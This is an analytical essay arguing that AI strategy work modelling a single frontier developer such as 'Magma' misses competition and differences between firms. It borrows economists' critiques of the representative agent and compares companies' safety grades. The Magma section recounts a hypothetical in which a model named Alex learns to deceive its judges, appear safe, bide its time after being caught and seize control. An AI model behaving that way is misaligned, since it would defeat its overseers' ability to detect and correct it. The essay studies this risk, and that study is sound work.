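# What AI alignment strategy misses when it models a single frontier developer

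## Strategy written for one imagined developer

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers worry most about systems more capable than people, because a misaligned one, which pursues other goals, might permanently escape human control. Frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, are closest to building such systems. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

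A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers in a large network until its output on some body of text or set of tasks improves. At the frontier, this takes vast amounts of computing power ("compute"), which requires specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. The developer then tests the model, sells access to it and uses it in-house, where models do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors.

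An alignment strategy is a plan for getting through this process without losing control. It is meant to settle how fast to train stronger models, how much to spend on making them safe, what evidence of safety to demand before using them, what to tell competitors, and when to stop. Much of the writing on these questions describes one imagined company's situation and what it should do. In this single-developer model, that company stands for the whole industry. Economists use a similar model, the "representative agent", an imagined decision-maker whose choices they assume are equal to the summed choices of a population.

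Everyone who uses the single-developer shortcut knows that other developers exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The important question is how an analysis with only one company in it treats the other developers.

### Magma

The best-known imagined developer is a company called Magma. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) describes how Magma might lose control of a model called Alex. Transformative AI here means AI that sets off an explosion in scientific and technological research. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of tasks, from software engineering to writing novels, and rewards whatever human judges and automatic measures score highly.

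Alex becomes a good planner and comes to understand how its own training works. The judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher score than honesty does. Training therefore pushes Alex to look safe at all times and to deceive the judges when that raises its score. Magma later sets many copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. The staff understand less and less of what the copies do, and seizing control becomes a better way to secure reward, or almost any other goal, than continuing to please the judges. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex will probably learn to wait for a better opportunity.

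Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions: AI companies race forward without pausing, this way of training scales all the way to transformative AI, and companies take only the obvious precautions against takeover. She wanted to see what would happen if companies raced and were this careless, without asserting that they would. She also wrote that the exact story was very unlikely to come true. Her assumptions are about multiple companies, but her story is about one. The racing assumption lets that one company represent the rest, because it excludes any company that would have stopped.

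In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published in August 2022, Holden Karnofsky asked what Magma, an imagined AI company, should do. In his version, Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, and it has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. It faces both "action risk", the chance that its own systems are misaligned and cause a catastrophe, and "inaction risk", the chance that it holds back and someone else, perhaps less careful, causes one. Magma tries to reduce both risks by building systems safe enough to find security holes before hostile systems do, speed up alignment research that it can share with competitors, and help governments monitor dangerous projects.

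Karnofsky wrote that he looked only at the leading lab "purely for convenience", and that he would say largely the same things about others. This is fair for the technical half of his advice, since a second company would also need to reward its models accurately and test them in unfamiliar situations. It is less fair for inaction risk, which comes entirely from what other developers do and depends on how many there are, how close behind they are and how careless they are. The months before competitors catch up are also available only to the leader, not to a company in fourth place.

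Karnofsky's second post on Magma, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, added one more actor, a hypothetical international agency that tracks dangerous projects and can press for their closure. He assumed that the agency and Magma were both "good actors" and trusted each other, and said he used two actors for simplicity. Other companies appear in the post as parties to deals. Magma might merge with them, or give them shares in itself so that they gain by cooperating. It might also share information with cautious labs that it would keep from incautious ones, but Karnofsky left open how it would tell them apart.

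Two forecasters who later worked through the scenario estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI. One gave 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 50, and the other gave 56 percent, with a range of 42 to 78. They thought that doubling the effort to reduce risk would change the level of risk by only about 3 percent and 0.4 percent respectively, in relative terms. Their estimates are not very precise, since they differ by 31 points even though the forecasters agree on the set-up. But their discussion includes an argument that applies only when there is a second firm. Suppose one firm has a 10 percent chance of producing a well-aligned system and its competitor has a 4 percent chance. When the stronger firm finishes its alignment work and tests the result, its estimate will usually fall, and in more than half of all cases it should fall below 4 percent. The firm should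 then prefer that its competitor deploy instead. The forecasters therefore suggested that labs agree in advance to deploy whichever system turns out best aligned, whoever built it.

In a plan from 2025, Magma's sole objective is to minimise risks on the scale of a takeover, by AI or by people using AI, even where this requires dangerous actions. The plan advises Magma to develop AI at roughly full speed until AI makes the company's software research about three times faster. Until then, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on warning the public, preparing to use AI for safety research, and securing its models against theft. Afterwards, it should aim either to hand research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its own staff or to join a long coordinated pause. Failing both, it may slow down alone and accept that others will overtake it. Whether it does so depends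 above all on whether it is still among the leaders.

This plan depends heavily on the developer's motive. Moving at full speed early on makes sense for a company that will later use its position to improve safety, but an ordinary commercial company could follow the first half of the advice and ignore the second. Several well-meaning companies could also all follow the plan, each moving at full speed to stay near the front, and end up no further ahead of one another than when they began.

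### One lab's compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer mathematically in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The developer divides its compute among inference (running finished models for paying customers), capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research (alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside a model). At "full speed", 45 percent of compute goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, while the total doubles every six months.

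Gan defines the takeoff period as the time from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. Better models speed up research, and so does more compute, though with diminishing returns. A lab that halves the share of compute going to capability research takes 22.1 months, only 4.1 months longer, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

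The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet, and it comes from two sources. State hazard arises from models already in operation: each month that the lab stays at one level of capability gives them another month in which to do harm. Step hazard arises from moving up a level, since the lab cannot be sure how a more powerful model will behave until it has trained one. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, however quickly or slowly the lab gains it. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which scales both down:

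hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained per month) × e^(−S)

Raising S by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard. Safety knowledge stays useful for every later model, so a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Doubling that share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns by studying the models it has deployed, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

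Slowing down therefore keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer, which adds state hazard without changing step hazard, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the next level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the added state hazard. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as he assumes, a small permanent cut in the share for capability research would raise the total hazard.

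None of this includes a second developer. Instead, a deadline requires the lab to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan takes the figure from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that proposal, a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake the lab at any of them.

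This reduces the rival to a single number, and the answer can depend on that number. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both this deadline and a cap on monthly hazard of about 0.05. The final model's state hazard, before any protection, is 57 times that cap. Even if the lab put all its compute into safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to meet the cap. It has 30 months, counting 18 of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If the rival were six months behind, the lab would have 24 months, and that minimum would rise to 72 percent.

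In the compute paper's main result, safety research takes chips from customers, mostly early in the takeoff. Gan lets a regulator withhold a limited amount of service from customers, worth about two months of what they would receive on average during the takeoff. Spending this budget to hold safety research at a constant 14.8 percent of compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The best rule that spends the same budget early puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start, returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale, and lowers the probability to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come, and customers lose little from early cuts because models are weaker and chips are fewer. Capability research keeps its full share throughout, so every milestone arrives on time and the deadline has no effect.

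Gan says the figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" alongside a guess that strict risk limits would bring the 75 down to about 40. Gan treated that 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and fitted the productivity of safety research to it, so the model has fairly effective safety research built in. Other forecasters start from much lower risks, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the same policy brings it to 14. The cumulative hazard falls by just under half in both cases, which is a more useful result than either final percentage. But that result depends on the danger ending with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues afterwards, a constant allocation on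 the same budget leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Advice, forecasts and policy

Writers use the single-developer model to advise a company, to forecast what an industry will do, and to judge what a policy would achieve, sometimes doing all three in one essay.

Modeling a single developer does the least harm when the aim is to advise one company. A company makes its own decisions, and it can treat everyone else as part of its surroundings as long as it describes them correctly. Disagreements then tend to be about the surroundings. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, took him to be implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland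 answered that making the risks that small would take many years of slowing, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, no company can make the risks very small on its own.

A single-developer model has to capture more when it is used for forecasting. Cotra drew a conclusion about humanity from a story about one firm, Magma. That inference is sound for failure, since a takeover by one company's systems affects everybody. It is weaker for success, because Magma could control its own systems for years while another developer fails to control its own, unless Magma's systems can also protect against other developers' systems. Karnofsky hoped they would, but that is a much larger task than aligning Magma's model, Alex. A probability that "Magma succeeds" therefore includes a forecast about every other developer, whether or not the forecaster states it.

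Policy proposals estimate their effects by modeling a single developer. The AI Futures Project considered a rule under which companies spend at least 70 percent of compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, and estimated how it would affect the pace of capability progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of the accounts an AI company might have to disclose, with 64 percent of compute going to capability research and 19 percent to serving customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI-driven progress by about a year. Such calculations estimate what would happen if companies obeyed, but not whether they would obey or what a developer outside the rule would do meanwhile. The lab in Gan's compute paper follows the rule and has no aims of its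 own.

All this work leaves out two separate things. The first is that there are several developers, which would matter even if they were identical. The AI Futures Project's worked example has three frontier companies. Gan represents them with one capability path and one total hazard, then divides the permitted hazard by three to get a limit of about 1.6 percent a month for each. In this model, no company's actions can affect the other two. Gan adds competition between labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and a second country in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

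Developers also differ, and the compute paper shows why this matters even for a question about one lab. In Gan's baseline, a lab loses less by taking chips for safety from customers than from capability research, provided customers could use all the compute that research would free at the end of the takeoff period. The reverse is true once capability research has more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, because each point taken from so large a share causes less delay. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending went to something other than paying customers, although that figure includes free users and the company's internal use. A regulator who based a single rule on one company's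 accounts could easily have chosen the wrong source of chips for another company, or for the same company a year later.

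## When economists may treat many agents as one

A regulator who takes one AI company's accounts as typical of the industry makes the kind of assumption economists often make about households. Economists know exactly when that assumption is correct, but the conditions are so strict that real economies almost never meet them. When the assumption is wrong, how much harm it does depends on the question being studied.

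The general problem is aggregation, or deriving the behaviour of a group from that of its members. To predict how a tax cut will change total spending, an economist could in principle add up the choices of millions of households, but it is much easier to ask how one representative household would spend the whole nation's income.

### From Edgeworth to Lucas

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth described each of two dealers as a "representative particular", with a class of competitors in the background. The two dealers could trade with each other, but Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, pointed out that modern macroeconomic models commonly have only one representative agent, who has nobody to trade with.

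Alfred Marshall wrote of a "representative firm" in 1890. Hoover (2001), in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, explains that Marshall meant a firm in the middle of its life rather than the average or median firm. Such a firm lacked the peculiarities of very young, small firms and very old, large ones, and Marshall used it to explain the market for a single product. Frank Ramsey came closer to the modern representative agent in 1928, when he treated the question of how much a nation should save as the problem of one planner with society's preferences. He did not ask how those preferences related to what people themselves wanted. Hoover suspects that the modern concept grew out of Ramsey's planner.

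The idea became standard after 1976, when Robert Lucas criticised the large forecasting models that governments used. Economists had fitted the equations in these models to past data, and Lucas argued that the equations would fail as soon as a government changed its policy, because people would adapt. Suppose a government has only ever made temporary tax cuts, and households have saved most of the money. An equation fitted to those years would predict the same response to a permanent cut, but households would probably spend much more of it.

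Economists responded by building models from things they thought policy could not change, mainly people's tastes and the available technology. This meant modelling individual decisions, and it was much easier to model one household's decisions than everyone's. Hoover objects that this does not solve the original problem. Nobody has a budget equal to national income, so a model of such a person still describes an aggregate, as the old forecasting models did. It assumes, without showing, that many households' decisions add up to those of a single household.

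### Gorman's condition

William Gorman worked out in 1953 what households must have in common for their total demand to depend only on prices and total income. Let v_i(p, w_i) be the highest level of satisfaction that household i can reach at prices p with income w_i. Gorman's condition is

v_i(p, w_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)·w_i

The term a_i(p) can differ from one household to the next, but b(p), which multiplies income, must be the same for all. A standard result called Roy's identity converts this into the amount of each good j that household i buys:

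x_ij = A_ij(p) + B_j(p)·w_i

Here B_j(p) is −(∂b/∂p_j)/b(p), which does not depend on i. Households can start from different amounts A_ij, but each buys the same extra quantity of good j with an extra unit of income. On a graph of purchases against income, the households' lines are straight and parallel. Taking 100 from one household and giving it to another lowers the first household's purchases of good j by 100·B_j and raises the second's by the same amount, so total purchases don't depend on how income is distributed.

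Jackson and Yariv (2018) note in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that essentially two kinds of tastes meet this condition. In one, people buy a fixed amount of most goods and put any extra income into a single remaining good. In the other, everyone divides their budget among goods in the same proportions, whether rich or poor. Neither describes real households, since poor families spend a larger share of income on food than rich ones.

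Hoover gives a simple case with two consumers in which the condition fails. Each divides income between spending now and spending later, and α is the weight that a household puts on later spending:

satisfaction = log(spending now) + α·log(spending later)

A household with these tastes does best by spending a share 1/(1 + α) of its income now. Suppose a thrifty household has an α of 4 and spends 20 percent, while a free-spending one has an α of 0.25 and spends 80 percent. If each has an income of 200, they spend 40 and 160, for a total of 200, or half of their joint income. A representative household with an α of 1 would also spend half.

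If 100 moves from the thrifty household to the free-spending one, the thrifty household spends 20 less and the other spends 80 more, so demand rises from 200 to 260. Average income has not changed. The representative still has 400 and still spends 200, so the model misses the whole increase.

An economist could fit a new representative to the new total by lowering α to about 0.54, even though neither household's tastes have changed. The representative's α depends partly on how money is divided between the households, so it isn't the kind of fixed taste parameter that Lucas and other critics of the old models wanted to build on.

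The representative in this example works as long as each household keeps half of the total income. If both incomes double, spending doubles too, and an α of 1 gives the right answer. Economists have proved more generally that tastes can differ if each household always divides its own budget in fixed proportions and its share of total income never changes. Gorman's condition is stricter because it has to hold for every possible distribution of income. The weaker condition may be nearly enough for a forecaster in a country where income shares hardly change, but it doesn't help anyone studying a policy that redistributes income.

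### What carries over to the total

Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that sensible households need not add up to a well-behaved economy, let alone one that resembles any of them.

A household's excess demand for a good is the amount it wants at given prices minus the amount it already owns. Only three features of a household's excess demand carry over to the total. It does not jump when prices change slightly, its overall value is zero because nobody can spend more than they own, and it depends only on relative prices. Debreu proved that any pattern of total excess demand with these three features could be produced by some set of households with ordinary textbook tastes, at least while no price is too close to zero.

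As a result, a group may choose one bundle of goods when another is available and later choose the second when the first is available, which a consistent individual would never do. Supply may also equal demand at several sets of prices, some of which may be unstable, so that a small disturbance drives the economy away from them. This makes it hard to compare the economy before and after a policy, because it is unclear where the economy will end up. Assuming a single representative household removes the problem, since a textbook individual's demand has one stable equilibrium. Kirman thinks this is largely why economists adopted the assumption.

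An economy can behave in any of these ways even when its households are nearly alike. Kirman and Koch showed this in 1986 for households with identical tastes and incomes that differ by arbitrarily little. Mantel had already shown that it can also happen when each household divides its budget in fixed proportions, if those proportions differ between households. Identical tastes and fixed proportions would together meet Gorman's condition, but neither is enough alone. Because the theorems allow any mix of households, they show that such behavior is possible but leave open whether any likely mix would produce it.

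### Kirman's four objections

Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". He said a one-person model cannot describe unemployment, which he regarded as people failing to coordinate, or a stock market, which needs buyers and sellers who disagree. Defenders could reply that they were studying other things, so he made four objections that also apply to models of other things.

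The most basic problem with treating many agents as one follows from the work of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu. There is no formal reason to expect a group of people who each pursue their own interests to act like one person pursuing one set of interests.

A representative that matches the group today may stop matching it when policy changes. Kirman's example comes from a 1991 paper by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe on margin requirements, which set how much of their own money investors must put up when they borrow to buy shares. Some people had proposed stricter requirements to make share prices less volatile. Kupiec and Sharpe built an economy that had a representative investor, then added a requirement that constrained only some of the investors. The new economy also had a representative, but a different one, so an economist who had studied how the original representative would react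 to the rule would have reached the wrong conclusion. John Geweke found a similar error in estimates of the effect of production subsidies.

This objection is the most damaging for policy work, because many policies are meant to affect some people more than others. Lucas's critique also applies to the models it inspired. He wanted economists to rely on features that stay the same when policy changes, but a representative agent's tastes may change with policy even when every real person's tastes stay the same.

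Kirman's third objection is about welfare. Even if a representative makes exactly the choices that the group makes, both before and after a policy, an economist who recommends the situation the representative prefers may choose the one that everyone in the group likes less. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed a numerical example with two people, who have fairly standard tastes and fixed shares of total income, and two situations with different prices and total incomes. The representative prefers what it buys in situation *a* to what it buys in situation *b*, but both people prefer *b*.

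This is possible because the representative's tastes only have to reproduce the group's total purchases. They contain no information about who consumes what, which is what makes each person better or worse off. Jerison's example shows that a representative can predict behaviour perfectly and still be useless as a guide to what is good for the group, though it does not show how often such reversals occur.

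The last objection is that when a representative-agent model fits the data badly, a test on total figures cannot show why. The theory of individual behaviour may be wrong, or the only mistake may be treating many people as one. For instance, economists had puzzled over why total consumption in the United States was so smooth. According to a common theory, people spend in line with the income they expect over the long run. Changes in American labour income tended to last, so a single household following the theory should have adjusted its spending by more than the total figures showed. To keep the theory, some economists gave the representative household a more complicated view of the future. Richard Clarida instead modelled households that followed the theory, saved for retirement and differed only in age. Their total consumption was about as smooth as the real figures, so the puzzle may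 have come from the assumption of a single household.

### A group unlike its members

Jackson and Yariv studied the form of the problem that most economists now meet. A modeller typically assumes that people's tastes differ in only one number, such as how much they dislike risk or how much they value the future. The modeller then gives the representative agent tastes of the same form, with its own value of that number. Jackson and Yariv asked when such an agent can correctly represent at least one group of people, under at least one weighting of their interests.

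If each person has their own share of the goods, treating many agents as one is correct only when each person's satisfaction rises linearly with what they get. A second million would be worth as much to someone as the first, and nobody would dislike risk. Economists almost never assume this. If everyone shares the same outcome, as with a public park, the condition is looser, but it still excludes nearly all the families of preferences in common use.

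Jackson and Yariv's example uses people who each have a fixed coefficient of risk aversion, whatever the size of the reward. If two such people have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 and are given equal weight, the paper's formula puts the pair's coefficient at 0.5 for a shared reward of 1 but only 0.24 for a shared reward of 100. The pair becomes less cautious as the stakes grow, even though neither person does. No single coefficient describes the pair, because the average of 0.5 is correct only for a reward of 1.

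Something similar happens with patience, as Jackson and Yariv had shown in earlier work. Suppose one person values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit today, another values it at 50 percent, and each applies their own discount again for every further year. With equal weights, the pair values next year's benefit at 70 percent and the following year's at 53 percent. If they can have 10 units today or 13.5 next year, they take the 10, since the 13.5 is worth only 9.45 today. If they can have 10 units next year or 13.5 the year after, they prefer to wait. When next year comes, they will change their minds and take the 10, although neither person alone would change their mind.

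The title of Jackson and Yariv's paper slightly overstates its results. A group that shares an outcome can still have a single measure of welfare, the weighted sum of its members' satisfaction. If every member is risk-averse, that measure is too. But the group has no representative of the same type as its members, so an economist cannot estimate people's tastes, take the average, and expect someone with those average tastes to choose as the group would.

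### When the average is nearly enough

Few defenders of the representative agent claim that Gorman's condition holds. Arthur Lewbel, who found some of the most general conditions for exact aggregation, called the representative consumer "a purely mathematical result" that need not have economic content. He predicted that economists would keep using it because it simplifies their work so much. Kirman compared that reasoning to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

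A better defence is that a representative-agent model may be an idealisation, like the ideal gas laws. No real gas obeys those laws exactly, but they give physicists good answers at moderate temperatures and low pressures. Hoover accepts this defence, provided economists judge the model by how well it works. He expects it to help with the direction of some effects but to be much less reliable about their size.

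The strongest evidence for the defence came from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in 1998. They modelled an economy of many households whose incomes rise and fall unpredictably and who can protect themselves only by saving. To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast interest rates and wages. These depend on how much everyone else will save, which depends on how wealth is distributed, so in principle each household would need to track the entire distribution. Krusell and Smith found that average wealth was enough to make almost perfect forecasts. Total output, consumption and investment also responded to changes in productivity almost exactly as they would have with one representative household.

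In *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks*, Kaplan and Violante (2018) explain why economists can sometimes treat many households as one when modeling total saving. Rich households hold most of the wealth. They have enough savings to get through a bad year, and they save a roughly constant share of any extra wealth. Households close to their borrowing limit behave quite differently, but they own so little that they hardly affect the total. Gorman's condition therefore nearly holds among the households that matter for total saving, even though it fails across the population.

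Many economists took this to mean that models with one household and models with many were essentially equivalent. Models with many households were much harder to solve, so economists saw little reason to use them to study booms and recessions. Kaplan and Violante think this was a misreading. Krusell and Smith had tested a particular change in a particular economy. Poor households own little of the capital but do a larger share of the spending, so they matter more for questions about spending. Even when average wealth is a good basis for forecasts, an economy with many households can respond to policy quite differently from an economy with one.

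The misreading became a serious problem in the financial crisis of 2008. Falling house prices hit some families much harder than others, and how much those families cut their spending depended on how much cash and credit they had. Economists could not study these differences using a model with only one household.

### One rate cut in three kinds of model

A cut in interest rates can raise consumption in two ways. The direct effect is that saving becomes less rewarding, so households spend more now even if their incomes stay the same. The indirect effect is that firms then sell more and need more workers, so incomes rise and households spend some of the extra income. In *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018) measured both effects in models with one household, two types of household, and many households. HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian". New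 Keynesian models are a common class of models in which firms are slow to change their prices.

With one household, the direct share of the effect is η/(ρ + η), where ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future and η is the speed at which interest rates return to normal, both per quarter. With realistic values of ρ = 0.005 and η = 0.5, the direct share is 99 percent. The indirect effect is tiny because a household that plans over its whole future spends only about 0.5 percent of a temporary gain in income within a quarter. Studies of American tax rebates in 2001 and 2008 found that real households spent far more, about 15 to 25 percent of the money within a quarter on nondurable goods alone.

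Two-type models fall between one household and many. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw introduced one in 1989 with "savers", who plan ahead, and "spenders", who spend all their income as it arrives. This adds only one number, the fraction of households that are spenders. Kaplan and colleagues set it at 30 percent because about that share of American households have almost no money they can easily draw on. Spenders ignore interest rates, so the direct share falls to 69 percent.

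The total effect stays exactly the same in the simplest version. When savers spend more, their purchases become other people's income. Spenders spend 30 percent of each extra unit of income in the economy, which creates more income, and so on. These rounds multiply the initial increase by 1/0.7, which offsets the smaller direct effect. A forecaster who used one household would predict the rise in consumption correctly but misidentify its cause.

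But that match can fail if the government has debt, because lower rates reduce its interest payments and it can pass some of the savings on to households. With one household this makes no difference, because the household gains from the transfer what it loses in interest on its government bonds. Spenders own no bonds and spend whatever they receive, so a transfer to them makes the rate cut more powerful.

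In the many-household model, people differ in income, in ready money and in wealth that is hard to sell quickly, such as houses and retirement accounts. Some fairly wealthy people live from month to month because nearly all their wealth is of this second kind. On average, households spend 16 percent of an unexpected 500 dollars within a quarter, which fits the evidence from the tax rebates. Even those with some ready money respond only weakly to lower interest rates, because they worry about running short later, they earn less on their savings, and some move money into better-paying assets instead of spending it. Savers in the two-type model don't worry about running short, so that model still overstates the role of the direct effect.

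The results of Kaplan and colleagues for the main versions are:

| Households in the model | Direct share of the effect | Total effect on consumption (one household = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 1.0 |
| Two types, no government debt | 69% | 1.0 |
| Two types, with government debt | 57% | 1.2 |
| Many | 19% | 1.5 |

The different channels lead to different advice. In the one-household model, a central bank only has to lower rates, and a large, brief cut works as well as a small, long one if they add up to the same amount. In the many-household model, the large, brief cut can do more. The effect also depends heavily on what the government does with its savings on interest, and roughly halves if the government reduces its debt for a while before it raises transfers. A central bank that relied on the one-household model would miss this dependence.

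The small direct effect is fairly robust. When Kaplan and colleagues varied borrowing limits, the cost of credit and several other assumptions, the indirect share stayed around 80 percent, though it fell to about 60 percent when government debt absorbed the change in interest payments. A later article, *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, made it costly for firms to change their investment quickly. Wages then rose by less and share prices by more, so more of the gain went to wealthy shareholders. Most of the increase in consumption was still indirect.

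Kaplan and Violante conclude that a model with one representative household can be good enough for some questions. They compared it with a model of many different households after several kinds of shock. When households suddenly became less patient, both models gave the same totals for much the same reasons. After a change in technology, the totals were again similar, but the reasons differed. After changes in government spending or interest rates, even the totals differed. A representative-agent model that works for one kind of shock therefore may not work for another.

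### Many small households and a few large firms

Differences between people can even make a total more predictable. Antoine Cournot noticed in the nineteenth century that total demand can be smooth when each person's demand is erratic. Suppose each person stops buying a product once its price passes some limit. Total demand collapses at a single price if everyone has the same limit, but declines gradually as the price rises if a million people each have a different one.

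Despite his objections, Kirman saw promise in work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont, in which a wide enough spread of incomes or tastes gives an economy a single stable equilibrium. In Grandmont's version, people need not choose sensibly, as long as they stay within their budgets. Aggregate behavior can thus be regular without a representative agent. But this regularity comes from having large numbers of people, and there are few frontier AI developers.

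Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, studied what happens when a few members of a group are very large. He began with an economy of N firms whose fortunes vary independently. If σ is the volatility of a single firm's growth, the volatility of the whole economy's growth is

σ × √(sum of the squared shares of output)

If all the firms are the same size, this equals σ/√N. A typical firm's growth varies by about 12 percent a year. With a million equal firms, the economy's growth would vary by 12 percent divided by 1,000, or 0.012 percent. Growth in actual economies varies by around 1 percent, so economists had generally looked for causes that affect all firms at once, such as wars or changes in policy.

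In the United States, the number of firms above a given size roughly halves each time that size doubles, so a few firms are enormous. Gabaix proved that volatility then shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms and ln is the natural logarithm, rather than 1/√N, as it would if firms were equal. For a million firms, √N is 1,000 but ln N is only about 14. Using 2008 sales, he calculated that independent events at individual firms would make American productivity growth vary by 0.63 percent a year, before any knock-on effects. An economy of about 360 equal firms would vary as much.

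He then tested this with data on the 100 largest American firms. He took the difference between each firm's growth and the average, and weighted it by the firm's sales. The sum accounted for about a third of the year-to-year variation in national growth. Some of that could reflect events that hit a whole industry, but the result held up when he controlled more carefully for shared shocks. A single company can matter even more in a smaller country. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000.

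Suppose there are three frontier developers of equal size, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, and each one's spending on safety research varies independently. The same formula implies that their total spending would vary, in percentage terms, 58 percent as much as a single developer's. The figure would be 62 percent if their shares were 50, 30 and 20 percent, and 0.1 percent if there were a million equal developers. A new chief executive or a failed training run at one of three companies therefore matters to the whole industry, and a model of an average developer leaves it out.

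A large developer is also not equivalent to many small ones. Gabaix points out that if Walmart doubles its number of shops, its growth does not become steadier, because the same head office decisions affect the new shops. Similarly, a developer's million copies of one model are not independent systems whose flaws might cancel out.

Economists had a good practical reason to use a representative household, since nobody can trace the decisions of millions of real ones. That reason is much weaker for frontier developers, because an analyst can describe each of them separately. An economist can work out one household's choices while holding everyone else's fixed, because a single household is too small to affect prices. Adding up separate analyses of frontier developers may still give the wrong answer, because each developer is large enough that its choices change what the others do.

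## How far frontier developers differ

Frontier developers differ in safety culture, capability, incentives and jurisdiction. A company's location is public, and its main source of money usually is too. Capability is harder to judge because companies choose which models to release. Safety culture is the hardest to judge. It consists of the habits and priorities that determine what people at a company do when safety conflicts with something else they want, and outsiders mostly infer it from documents and from tests on finished models.

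### Nine companies, from C+ to F

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the widest comparison of safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company then had no model in the top ten.

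The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the evidence came from material the companies had published, and the institute also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most within a domain. The institute converted the grades to numbers, counting a C as 2, a B as 3 and so on, then averaged them for each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

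| Developer | Based in | Main source of money | Leading models | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | AI sales, investors | Closed | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | United States | AI sales, investors | Closed | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with an American owner | Advertising | Closed | C (2.01) |
| Meta | United States | Advertising | Closed | D+ (1.32) |
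| Z.ai | China | AI sales, investors | Open | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Online retail, cloud computing | Mostly open | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | United States | SpaceX, its owner | Closed | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | Its founder's hedge fund | Open | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | AI sales, investors | Mostly open | F (0.33) |

The top three companies document how they test for dangerous capabilities, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. Meta does some of this, and the reviewers found little of substance to assess at the rest. The top four and xAI have published safety frameworks, while the other four have none. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy.

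xAI shows that a company can publish a framework and still fail. Its framework gives nobody defined authority to make decisions, and no procedure connects a bad test result to a decision about release. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also marked xAI down for reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

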